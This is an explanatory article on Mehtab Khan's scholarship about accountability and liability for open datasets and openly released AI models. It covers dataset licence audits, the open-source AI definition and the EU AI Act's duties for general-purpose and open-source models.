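# Mehtab Khan on Accountability for Open-Source and Openly Released AI Models

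## Who Mehtab Khan is and what "open" means in AI

Mehtab Khan is a law professor at Cleveland State University who writes on copyright, platform governance and artificial intelligence. Some of her work is about openness, the practice of putting data, software or AI models online for anyone to download and reuse. Several groups usually contribute to an AI system. One collects data, another trains a model on it, and others adapt the model or sell a service built on it. Groups that give their work away may never learn who used it, and when the finished system harms someone, it can be hard to tell who should be held responsible. Khan argues, mainly in her work on datasets, that the label "open" does not settle that question.

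Khan's published work is mostly about accountability, which is the duty to explain, document and answer for one's choices. This is wider than liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear another legal penalty for it. Accountability may include liability.

### Career and works

Khan studied law in Lahore and then at the University of California, Berkeley. Her curriculum vitae (Khan, 2024) lists early posts at several organisations that campaign for access to knowledge or depend on it. In 2015 she was a fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and an intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In the summer of 2018 she held a research fellowship at Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used family of open licences. An open licence is a rights holder's standing permission for the public to use and share a work, sometimes with conditions.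 At Creative Commons she advised on how far indigenous knowledge is compatible with such licences.

She finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2021 with a dissertation titled "The Role of Intermediaries in Shaping Fair Use". Fair use is the American rule that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and the intermediaries are internet platforms. According to Cleveland State University College of Law's faculty page *Khan, Mehtab*, the research grew partly out of how Google and Wikipedia handle copyright rules to make knowledge more accessible. A dataset curator, the person or organization that selects, labels and publishes the data, is in a similar position between the people who made the material and the people who use it.

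From July 2021 to August 2023 Khan was a resident fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, where she also directed a joint programme with Wikimedia on intermediaries. She then spent a year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and joined Cleveland State in August 2024. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Mehtab Khan*, she has more recently written on AI and access to knowledge and on the governance of cultural property.

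Her texts on openness and responsibility, in order of date, are these:

- September 2018: "Traditional Knowledge and Creative Commons", a white paper by Khan alone, from the time of her fellowship.
- July 2021: Khan, *Contextualizing 'Open Data' and AI*, a short solo essay on open datasets. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, published it under the title "Open" in a series on AI vocabulary.
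- September 2022: Khan and Hanna (2022), *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, a law review article with Alex Hanna on the legal issues at each stage of making a dataset. The *Ohio State Technology Law Journal* took it for its 2023 volume.
- 2023: "Five Considerations to Guide the Regulation of 'General Purpose AI'", a joint policy brief by Khan and other specialists on the European Union's AI Act. General-purpose AI is AI that people can adapt to many tasks and build into many other systems.
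- 2023: "AI Art and its Impact on Artists", a conference paper by nine authors, Khan among them, who call for rules that force companies to disclose their training data.
- 2023: "Framing Online Speech Governance as an Algorithmic Accountability Issue", a solo article in which Khan urges regulators to examine how companies develop moderation and text-generation tools, rather than judging the tools' errors case by case.
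- September 2024: three works in progress by Khan alone, on fair use, on legal protection for generative AI platforms, and on the use of open data in AI.
- January 2026: *Access to Datasets* (2026), an unpublished solo draft on access to data as a public good. Khan took it to the annual meeting of American law schools and, on 16 January, to the Law & Technology Workshop (2026).

### What a developer can release

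Open-source software has code published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. An ordinary program is almost entirely code, but an AI model has more parts because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Instead, the original developer, meaning whoever trains the model and first makes it available, runs training code on a large body of data. This produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Reading the weights directly reveals very little about where they came from.

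| Component | What it is | What is hard or impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers | Running the model on one's own machines, or training it further |
| Running code and architecture | The software and design that turn an input into an output using the weights | Making any use of the weights |
| Training code | The programs and settings for filtering data and training the model | Repeating or checking the training |
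| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Finding out whose work or personal details went in |
| Documentation | A written account of sources, labelling, tests and known faults | Judging whether the model suits a particular use |

A developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code. Companies may publish only the weights because free weights attract users and outside improvements, while the training data may contain copyrighted or personal material that the company has no right to republish or would rather not show to a potential plaintiff. Conversely, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private, although Khan notes that large language models of that kind learned from openly available material on sites such as Reddit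 and Wikipedia.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, extend the list. They describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, with different parties controlling each, and they reject the premise that a system is simply open or closed. In their view, making a component more open serves some goals and damages others. Describing a release by its components suits questions of responsibility better than a single label does, because different parties make the components and know different things about them.

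### The current definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a definition for AI in October 2024. The Open Source Initiative counts a system as open-source AI if the terms and manner of its release leave everyone free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. For a machine-learning system, the developer must make three things available:

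- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete source code for training and running the system;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

The third item was a compromise. Developers do not have to publish the training data (BigDATAwire, 2024), but they must describe all of it, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list any data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties. Weights alone therefore do not qualify, however permissive their licence. A model whose licence forbids particular uses, such as surveillance, does not qualify either, because the first freedom covers use for any purpose.

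A licence gives permission to do something that a legal right would otherwise forbid, and it is unclear whether copyright or any other right covers a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The Initiative therefore requires no specific legal mechanism for parameters, which "may be free by their nature" or may need a licence, and it expects the legal system to clarify this over time. The definition is a private standard for the use of a label, and it contains no rule about who pays when a system does damage.

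Version 1.0 was still the listed version when the Open Source Initiative published *ATO 2026* (2026) on 1 December 2026, though that version's future is under discussion. Three weeks earlier, the organisation announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings on the subject.

Many well-known models do not meet the definition. In slides from January 2025, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, put Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite outside it and listed OLMo and BLOOM among its examples of open-source AI. The French company Mistral released Clipstral, an open-weight model, around the start of December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news digest, describes it as a model of 1.24 billion parameters for searching images, video and text, under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard software licence lets anyone use,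 alter and redistribute the work, commercially or not, if they keep certain notices. It does not by itself make Clipstral open-source AI, because the definition also requires the training code and the account of the data.

Open-weight models are now numerous and capable enough that these distinctions matter in practice. The same digest includes figures from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, which counts more than three million public models on its site and puts open models two to five months behind the best proprietary ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough*, the US administration is considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies have warned against "premature restrictions" on open weights.

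### Who might be liable

Suppose a company trains a language model and posts the weights online. A software firm downloads them and trains the model further on medical text, which weakens the safeguards that made the model decline risky questions. A chain of clinics then builds the altered model into an app for patients. The app recommends a dangerous dose, and a patient who takes it ends up in hospital.

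The patient could sue the clinics, the software firm or the original developer. The clinics and the software firm are downstream actors, a term for anyone who adapts, deploys or uses a model or dataset that someone else made. A determined lawyer might also sue the website that hosted the weights, or the curator of a dataset that contained the wrong dose. The patient has two main routes under American law, though the details vary by state.

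To prove negligence, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and thereby caused an actual injury. The clinics are the easiest defendants to pursue, since they chose the app and offered it to their own patients. The original developer would reply that it had no dealings with the patient and that the software firm's changes were the real cause. Much would then depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Further training is one of the main uses of downloaded weights, so the patient could argue that a careful developer would have expected safeguards to weaken and tested for this before release. The developer also cannot recall or repair copies already on other people's machines, which makes the decision to publish more consequential.

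In a product liability claim, the patient must show that a business supplied a product, that the product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. For a manufacturing defect, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. For design and warnings, many courts ask something close to a negligence question, such as whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Each part of this is hard to apply to an open-weight model. Courts developed the doctrine for physical goods and disagree about software, rules about sellers don't fit a free download well, and a manufacturer can often avoid liability if someone else substantially changed the product before it reached the person who was hurt.

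A medical handbook's author could sue for copyright infringement if the handbook was in the training data, even if no patient was harmed. The author must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected parts of the work, or distributed copies of it, without permission. Innocent intent is not a defence to direct infringement, but fair use is. Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?* counts more than 70 suits by copyright owners against AI companies, centred on whether using their work for training is fair use. For open-weight models, there is also a dispute over whether the weights themselves can be a copy of the works. If they can, anyone who shares the weights may also be distributing those works.

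Khan's own writing on legal responsibility is mainly about copyright and platforms. She summarises her draft on fair use as arguing that courts should look at decisions made during AI development to identify which conduct infringes copyright and who should be responsible. In her draft on platforms, she argues for a safe harbour that would shield platforms from liability, within set limits, when they host generative AI output or let users create it. She therefore does not want every loss to fall on whoever supplied the technology.

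### The gap in Khan's published record

The AI Now Institute's undated biography, *Mehtab Khan*, describes her as working on "the regulation of open AI models" while a fellow at Harvard, which dates the remark to the 2023–2024 academic year. Searches for articles, talks, interviews and testimony from 2024 to 2026 found no published piece by Khan devoted to that subject. The talks she lists for the first half of 2024 deal with copyright, elections, journalism and data governance. In December 2024 she announced on Bluesky (mehtab.bsky.social) that she would lead a roundtable on copyright, creativity and AI at a machine-learning conference. The closest title among her talks is "Open Licenses for Datasets and AI Technologies", a panel she organised for Creative Commons in 2020.

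One possible exception is testimony to the Ohio legislature. Cleveland State University College of Law's *From the Deans' Suite* (2025) reports that Khan and her colleague Cory Scott testified in November 2025 on the proposed Right to Compute Act, a bill to limit further regulation of certain computational systems. The witness list for 13 November in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* includes Scott but not Khan. No text of her testimony has been found, and it is unknown whether she discussed open models.

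The 2023 brief, which Khan co-wrote, is the work on her list closest to the subject of model release, but it covers general-purpose AI as a whole. Readers have to infer her position on model weights from her writing about data.

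## Khan on open datasets and the limits of licences

Khan makes her most developed solo argument about openness in her 2021 essay on open data. She follows the data from collection to release, then asks what people can do when its use harms them.

### The argument of the 2021 essay

Khan begins with how curators build large open datasets, which they do by scraping (copying web pages in bulk with software) social media and sources such as Wikipedia. She objects to the usual description of this material as "publicly available" because the phrase has no fixed meaning. Curators and policymakers negotiate what it means, and the law varies by place. Illinois restricts the collection of biometric data such as face scans, California gives consumers rights over their personal information, and the European Union regulates all personal data. Many countries in the Global South have weaker rules or almost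 none, so the same use of a photograph can give a person a legal claim in one place but not in another.

Khan's main example of circulation is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled web images used to train programs to recognise objects. Developers have also used it for surveillance and military targeting systems. Its labels for people included "wrongdoer", and some were racist or sexist. ImageNet is also a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, so researchers want easy access to it and its categories become defaults elsewhere. In 2021 anyone could download it under what she called a "brief and somewhat vague" notice, and some other datasets had no terms at all. Because curators decide what to include, how to label it and how to handle legal obstacles, Khan concludes that their legal obligations, and those of hosting websites, need clarifying. She does not say what the obligations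 should be, or whether a curator who breaches them should pay compensation.

Khan then turns to people outside the countries where companies build these systems. Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition software to government agencies. Its customers have included state agencies in the United Arab Emirates, where the law discriminates against LGBTQ people. A person there may be both in the company's data and a target of its software, without being able to see how either works. American lawsuits against Clearview centred on the US constitutional right to free speech, and Khan doubted that they would help anyone abroad. European regulators took a firmer line and found Clearview's use of publicly accessible data unlawful, according to a comment to the US government by the privacy researcher Jennifer King (hosted by Stanford HAI, 2023). The imbalance Khan describes extends beyond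 Clearview. Kaaniru (2025) reports in *Ethical AI Development in Kenya* that most AI tools in Kenyan education, farming, health and business come from large foreign organisations.

Clearview is an awkward example for an argument about open datasets, because the company scraped public websites itself and better terms on published datasets would not have stopped it. The case is evidence against assuming that people may use whatever is publicly visible. ImageNet is a better example of what happens when a curator gives a dataset to everyone.

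An open licence can itself cause an Indigenous community to lose control over the meaning and use of its knowledge. Copyright in a recording or photograph usually belongs to the person who made it, who can license it openly without asking the community whose song or ceremony it captures. Khan adds that people online easily mistake traditional knowledge for public domain material, which anyone may use freely, and she fears that open datasets will repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

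Her remedies are mostly about explanation. She says designers should "show their work" and points to proposals that curators complete datasheets, which are standard questionnaires about how and why they made a dataset. Curators have only partly adopted this practice. In *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) reviewed dataset papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found datasheets with 48% of those from 2021, 62% from 2022 and 53% from 2023. Khan also recognises that documentation helps people only if they can take it to a court or regulator. She asks how a dataset can be open if the people in it are "closed to meaningful action when harmed".

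### The framework of Khan and Hanna

Khan's 2022 article with Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, gives this argument more structure. Making a large dataset takes dozens of decisions, and Khan and Hanna object that earlier discussions treated them all as part of a general debate about bias. They divide the work into stages, identify the subjects who may suffer harm at each one, and set out both in a matrix. They then use the matrix to find basic legal issues that arise when curators collect data, after developers have used it to build and evaluate models, and when someone distributes it more widely.

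Treating distribution as a separate stage matters because data that was collected lawfully may still be unlawful to distribute. A hospital, for example, may hold scans lawfully but have no right to post them for anyone to download. Copyright and privacy law, the two fields Khan and Hanna emphasise, can also protect different people at this stage. With a picture, copyright protects whoever made it and privacy law protects whoever is in it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, makes the related argument that when curators create and share datasets without legal safeguards, a "Legal Protection Debt" builds up for everyone at later stages.

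King recommended the article to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for comments on AI accountability. She called it an excellent overview of new accountability mechanisms and of who suffers informational harms at each stage. But she cautioned that employees and researchers at large technology companies had developed most of these mechanisms, because those companies held the data and computing power. She said academics and civil society groups had little chance to test the proposals, and asked for wider access to models, data and computing.

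### One photograph, from website to harm

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a wedding guest online under an open licence that requires only credit. A university lab scrapes the picture into an open dataset of faces and limits the dataset to non-commercial research. A stranger uploads a copy of the dataset to another platform without the licence terms. A start-up trains a face-recognition model on that copy and publishes the weights under a permissive licence that allows almost any use. A shop uses the model to look for known thieves, and guards detain the guest after a false match.

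| Step | Who made a choice | What a licence can require | What a licence cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The photographer posted the picture and picked the licence | Credit to the photographer | Supply the guest's consent |
| Open dataset | The lab selected and labelled the picture and wrote the terms | Non-commercial use, and the same terms on every copy | Give away rights that belong to the photographer or the guest |
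| Copied version | The stranger dropped the terms, and the platform accepted the upload | That anyone sharing a copy keeps the terms attached | Inform people who find a copy without them |
| Model | The start-up chose the data and a new licence | Limits on models trained on the data, if the terms mention them | Settle whether weights legally count as a copy of the pictures |
| Harmful use | The shop chose the model and acted on the match | No surveillance, if the start-up had attached such a term to the weights | Compensate the guest |

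The guest is not a party to any of these licences, so her protection has to come from privacy or data-protection law. *Building Legal Datasets* (2021) explains that people can withdraw consent, and that European, Chinese and Californian law let them ask for their data to be corrected or erased. ImageNet's maintainers blurred the faces in their images for privacy reasons, but this does not change copies that people have already downloaded. King also points out that a deletion right leaves each individual to chase hundreds or even thousands of data collectors.

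Whether the lab's terms bind the start-up depends on whether they are enforced through contract or copyright. A contract binds only those who accepted it, and the start-up never saw the terms. Under copyright, someone who copies protected work without permission can infringe even if they never read the terms. But the lab owns at most its own contribution, such as the labels or an original selection of pictures. If the start-up's copying counts as fair use, the lab cannot use copyright to enforce the non-commercial condition.

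### How dataset licences fare in practice

A month after Khan's essay appeared, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) reported in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* on what had happened to three datasets of pictures of people, chosen from a list of 54. Labeled Faces in the Wild was the most cited on the list, and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC were the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. The researchers examined 946 papers that cited one of the three datasets or a derivative of one, and recorded which data each paper used.

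MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research. Of 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it, 3 kept that restriction and 18 applied licences that permit commercial use. Researchers also kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after both datasets were withdrawn in April 2019. In a 20% sample of papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in work published in 2020, mostly through derived versions. Microsoft's licence disappeared with the MS-Celeb-1M website, so people who still had copies of the dataset could no longer consult the official terms.

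The researchers also identified a loophole. Training a commercial model directly on ImageNet would fairly clearly break the dataset's non-commercial terms, but a company can get much the same benefit by downloading a model that someone else has trained on it. One developer wrote in an online discussion that people assume data licences do not apply to models "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues called this part of their work preliminary and anecdotal. The datasets they chose were also popular, and two were already notorious. They found no clear sign of commercial use of DukeMTMC.

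Later reviews also found problems with how dataset creators handled licences. Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 and found 36 with no explicit licence in the paper, in its supplements or on the hosting site. Some curators put new licences on material they did not own. The makers of MineDojo, for instance, licensed a collection that drew on YouTube, Reddit and a Minecraft wiki, each with its own terms. Another team declined to license its dataset because it could not identify the owners of the images.

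Hosting sites can multiply these faults. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, searched the data-sharing platform Kaggle for versions of ISIC, an archive of skin-lesion images used in melanoma research. They found 640 related datasets, which took up 2.35 terabytes, compared with 38 gigabytes for the original files. Several versions had no original source or licence listed, though each had been downloaded about 13,000 times. Editors at PhysioNet, a repository for medical data, check submissions and can send them back for missing information. Khan wants the duties of hosting sites clarified, and one duty could be to run similar checks.

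The broadest recent evidence comes from *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Queen's University in Canada. It traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application. About 62% of the chains included at least one item without a declared licence. In the 87,639 chains where every item had one, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. The rate was below 7% for every category of licence with stronger conditions. "Share-alike" licences, which require adaptations to carry the same terms, were kept in 739 of 15,678 chains.

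Jewitt and colleagues classed the most widely used version of ImageNet as having no declared licence, and traced it into 243 models and 1,709 applications. Yet the ImageNet terms that Peng and colleagues quoted limit use to non-commercial research and education. A curator's terms can therefore include a restriction that is missing from the label a developer sees on a sharing platform.

These figures measure labels, and a changed label does not prove that anyone broke a licence. Courts have not settled whether a model inherits the terms of its training data. The audit counted vague labels such as "other" as undeclared, which may inflate that total. It could cover only models whose makers list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Permissive terms may also seem unusually durable because application developers choose them by habit. Still, these limitations cannot fully explain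 the gap between 95% and 7%, which is consistent with what Peng and colleagues saw on a small scale five years earlier.

Permissive licences have few conditions, but they normally require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text and copyright notice. A separate audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lacked the licence text. A user who relies on such a label may have less permission than it suggests.

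A licence label can also be false from the start. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the authors had not agreed to it. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, Anthropic's Claude models were among those trained on it. When authors sued Anthropic, a federal judge ruled that the training was fair use, but that collecting and storing pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The case supports Khan's claim that an open label does not decide who is responsible. It also shows that authors have a stronger remedy than most people pictured in a face dataset, who have no copyright to enforce.

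### The case for better licences

In *Discit ergo est*, an article on training data and fair use, Mahari and Longpre defend a larger role for licences. In a version on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), they argue that enforceable licences for curated data encourage open sharing and transparency and help prevent misuse, because creators keep some control over what they release. Their argument is strongest for data the curator wrote or annotated, since the curator has rights to enforce, and weaker for scraped photographs.

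The audits also omit evidence that would count against this view. They record reuse that took place, but not cases where a company read a non-commercial term and chose other data, so they cannot show how much misuse licences deter.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that some of the failure comes from habit and missing tools. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, 74.2% of applications on the code-sharing site GitHub had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models. Courts do enforce such conditions. One in Milan held that a distributor who ignored an open-source licence's terms had lost its permission and was infringing copyright. Automatic checks could also help. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that they say can resolve 86.4% of licence conflicts in applications.

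Curators can also write better terms. Peng and colleagues advise them to state whether restrictions cover trained models, to keep the licence available after withdrawing the data, and to require permission for unforeseen adaptations. Lacuna Fund's *Dataset Hosting and Documentation Guidance* (2024) makes open licences the default for the datasets it funds, but lets applicants request stricter terms to protect privacy or prevent harm. For riskier material, curators can make the dataset less open by reviewing each request for access, as the creators of 20 of the datasets in Wu and colleagues' review did. This is probably the most effective of these controls.

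Stricter terms burden the people who obey them. Wahltinez and Rincón (2025), in *Data Licensing for Public Interest*, examined the terms of 301 COVID-19 datasets and found that complicated licensing made it harder to combine and share public health data. A health agency that respects the terms may give up on a dataset that a less careful company takes anyway.

None of this contradicts Khan, who listed vague and missing licence terms among the problems. Good licences would give curators more control over the companies that use their data, but people such as the wedding guest would still need rights of their own.

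### "Access to Datasets" and the case for a public good

In her January 2026 draft *Access to Datasets*, Khan argues that access to AI datasets is a core public good, comparable to open libraries and an open internet. She objects that large-scale commercial scraping favours companies rich enough to build private collections and overloads sites such as Wikipedia with automated traffic. Reddit and various archives have responded by restricting scraping, which Khan regards as a retreat from open access that threatens everyone's use of the web.

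She looks to libraries and other public institutions for an alternative. She takes as her example a release by Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative in the summer of 2025, which she puts at over a million books. Harvard Law School's *Food for AI thought and the library initiative improving AI's digital diet* gives the figure as nearly one million public domain works, in 254 languages and dating back to the 15th century. A library generally knows where its books came from, and readers can take their complaints to it. By contrast, Khan describes some scraped open datasets as poor in quality, untraceable and culturally narrow.

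The draft mostly completes the earlier criticism. In 2021 Khan already described openness as both a way to collaborate and a source of inequality, and she objected to release without context or recourse, not to sharing itself. Wider access may even help with accountability because, as King argued in 2023, outsiders cannot audit data they cannot obtain. But the draft is mainly about people and institutions that cannot get good data, whereas the earlier essay was mainly about people whom datasets expose to harm.

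Her older concerns still apply to the new proposal. Public domain status removes the copyright obstacle, but it does not address a community's objection to the publication of its ceremonies, and a library's collection may well include such material. It also means there is no copyright licence that could forbid surveillance. Khan says that any expansion must establish norms for public-interest use and address data governance, so she does not treat access as sufficient. Calling access a public good supports a claim about who should be able to use datasets, but leaves open who should compensate people harmed by that use.

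It is also unclear which datasets the principle covers. Cohen argues in *Public Utility for What?* that the very large collections held by dominant AI companies are themselves becoming infrastructure, and that regulators have neglected them while focusing on models. Opening up libraries would give smaller developers better material but leave those private collections closed.

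## Whether developers can disclaim responsibility for released models

Khan's work on datasets leaves open who should compensate the people harmed. In an April 2023 policy brief, she and other specialists addressed the related question of whether a company that trains a general-purpose model can leave responsibility for it to everyone who uses it later.

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the work with Khan. The institute also names Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. The brief does not attribute passages to individuals, so it shows what Khan endorsed but not which parts she wrote.

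### The exception that the brief attacked

The European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined high risk by how people use a system. A company that trained a model for no particular purpose therefore had few duties, unless it significantly modified the model for a high-risk use.

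In 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed giving original developers duties of their own. The full brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), quotes an exception that would exempt developers who had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions of use" or in other accompanying information, and had no "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

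If the company in the earlier example, whose weights ended up in an app for patients, had said in the model's instructions not to use it for any high-risk purpose, the company would have had none of the new duties unless it had good reason to expect misuse. The software firm and the clinics would have had to satisfy regulators without the company's help.

Khan and her co-authors object to such disclaimers mainly because they separate responsibility from control. The original developer chooses the data, designs the model and tests it. Downstream actors usually cannot examine the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. A disclaimer would pass all liability to the parties least able to reduce the risk, while the developer could still profit from their products. Khan and her co-authors say downstream actors "should certainly be accountable for the specific context" in which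 they apply a model, but think it wrong to make them answer alone for the developer's choices about data and design.

They also expect disclaimers to make developers less careful, since a developer that can escape its duties with a sentence in the documentation has less reason to test a model before release. They compare such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how companies use their data, and they expect the gap in knowledge to be wider for AI models. The Council's second condition would have applied to a developer that knew about misuse, but it also gave developers a reason not to look for misuse.

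The co-authors go too far when they claim that harms such as models producing hate speech or repeating memorised phone numbers and medical documents "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself" (GPAI means general-purpose AI). A company building an app can filter the model's output and, with enough access, train the model further. But it cannot remove memorised records from everyone else's copies, and it may not know which records to look for. These limits are a good reason to give developers duties, even though other companies can reduce the harm.

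Khan explained the approach in an interview with Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, using the example of a model that would let anyone imitate musicians without paying them (Hendrix, 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*). She said regulators would "go back and look at how the company's collecting data", including its sources and any licence terms it follows. Her article with Hanna examines each stage of making a dataset, and here she extends that approach to the company that trains the model.

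### Applying the argument to open weights

The brief does not treat open-source AI separately, as Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) noted. Irene Solaiman, then policy director at Hugging Face, was one of its co-authors. The AI Now Institute's announcement omits her, but the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* lists her among the project's leaders. Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open-source software, also signed the brief. Their involvement suggests that people with a stake in open release did not see the brief as an attack on it.

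The co-authors come closest to the subject when discussing evaluation, where they observe that a model's harms may spread widely if it is "made widely available", or stay within a consenting community if a small group develops and uses it. Applying the brief to open-weight models therefore requires inference, and some of its premises suit those models better than others.

The premise about control over training holds completely, because the developer chooses the data, design and testing before anyone downloads the weights. If it trained the model on medical records without permission, the clinics cannot undo that.

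Downstream actors can inspect and repair an open-weight model much better than the brief assumes. With a closed model, the software firm usually sends requests to the developer's servers, and the developer may change the model at any time. With the weights, the firm can run thousands of private tests on drug doses, keep a fixed version and train the model to correct its mistakes. The firm still cannot read the training data from the weights, and many small firms lack the staff or computing power for serious testing.

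How much of the objection still applies therefore depends on what the developer publishes besides the weights. If it also releases its data, training code and test results, other people can check most of the choices that concerned Khan and her co-authors. With only the weights, they can test how the model behaves but can't check how the developer made it.

The premise about profit is also weaker, though this varies by developer. The company in the example receives no fee from the clinics, but it may still gain customers for its paid services or free improvements from outside programmers. A university lab may gain little beyond reputation. The brief repeatedly describes developers as large companies with ample resources, so its argument about fairness applies better to Meta than to a student who posts a small model.

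Hosted models and open weights differ most in what the developer can do after release. Khan and her co-authors note that many systems still depend on the original developer, for example through its cloud service. A company that runs such a service can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every customer at once or shut the model down. It can do none of this to copies of open weights on other people's machines, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to stop misuse it cannot see.

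But the developer chose to give up that control and cannot reverse the choice, which is a reason for more scrutiny before release. Hendrix reports a similar view from Khan in the interview, that regulators should examine development before systems become widely available and their outcomes uncontrollable. An open-weight developer would have heavier duties before release and lighter ones afterwards. The software firm would answer for weakening the safeguards, and the clinics for offering the app to patients.

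The brief concerns a rule under which a developer's own statement would end its duties to the public. This is narrower than an objection to standard disclaimers, which would also cover most open-source software. The Apache 2.0 licence, for instance, supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and limits the contributors' liability. A volunteer can refuse to promise that a model works and still have a duty to describe how they trained it. A licence is also an arrangement between the developer and the people who take the model, and the patient never agreed to it.

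### What the AI Act requires of open models

The final AI Act matches the brief's position on the main question. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the market, duties that still apply if they disclaim high-risk uses. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, depending on what they publish.

To qualify, the provider must use a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It does not have to publish the training code or the detailed account of the data that the Open Source Initiative requires, so some open-weight models that don't meet the Initiative's definition can still qualify.

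The exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale damage. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
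| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

In a recital, or explanatory passage, the European Union's lawmakers say they kept the copyright policy and the summary because releasing a model under an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about its training data. Khan made much the same point about open datasets in 2021.

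The exception from the second duty is less consistent with the brief. The documentation is meant to give companies a good understanding of a model's abilities and limits, and the brief raised the concern that downstream actors would lack this sort of knowledge. Published weights let the software firm look for faults itself, but the original developer may already know about some of them.

In July 2025, the European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which state that they are not binding but will guide enforcement. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

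CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* explains that a provider loses the exception if it monetises the model, which gives legal weight to the brief's argument about profit. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines also let licences include reasonable safety terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative would reject a licence with such limits, but the Commission would let a developer forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exception, although those uses may be hard to detect.

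The guidelines also set out a main test for companies that alter a model. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes that a company has changed a model enough to take on a provider's duties only if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The software firm in the example would probably have used far less, so it would not become a provider. The test protects small firms from duties they could not meet. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a short round of training can weaken a model's safeguards.

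The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, adds a duty for companies whose AI systems are turned into high-risk ones by another company. The original provider must help the other company comply, including by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

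This rule closely resembles the disclaimer that Khan and her co-authors criticized, although it removes only the duty to help and leaves Article 53 unchanged. Unlike the Council's draft, it has no condition about foreseeable misuse. Because the rule concerns AI systems, it may not cover a developer that publishes only a model.

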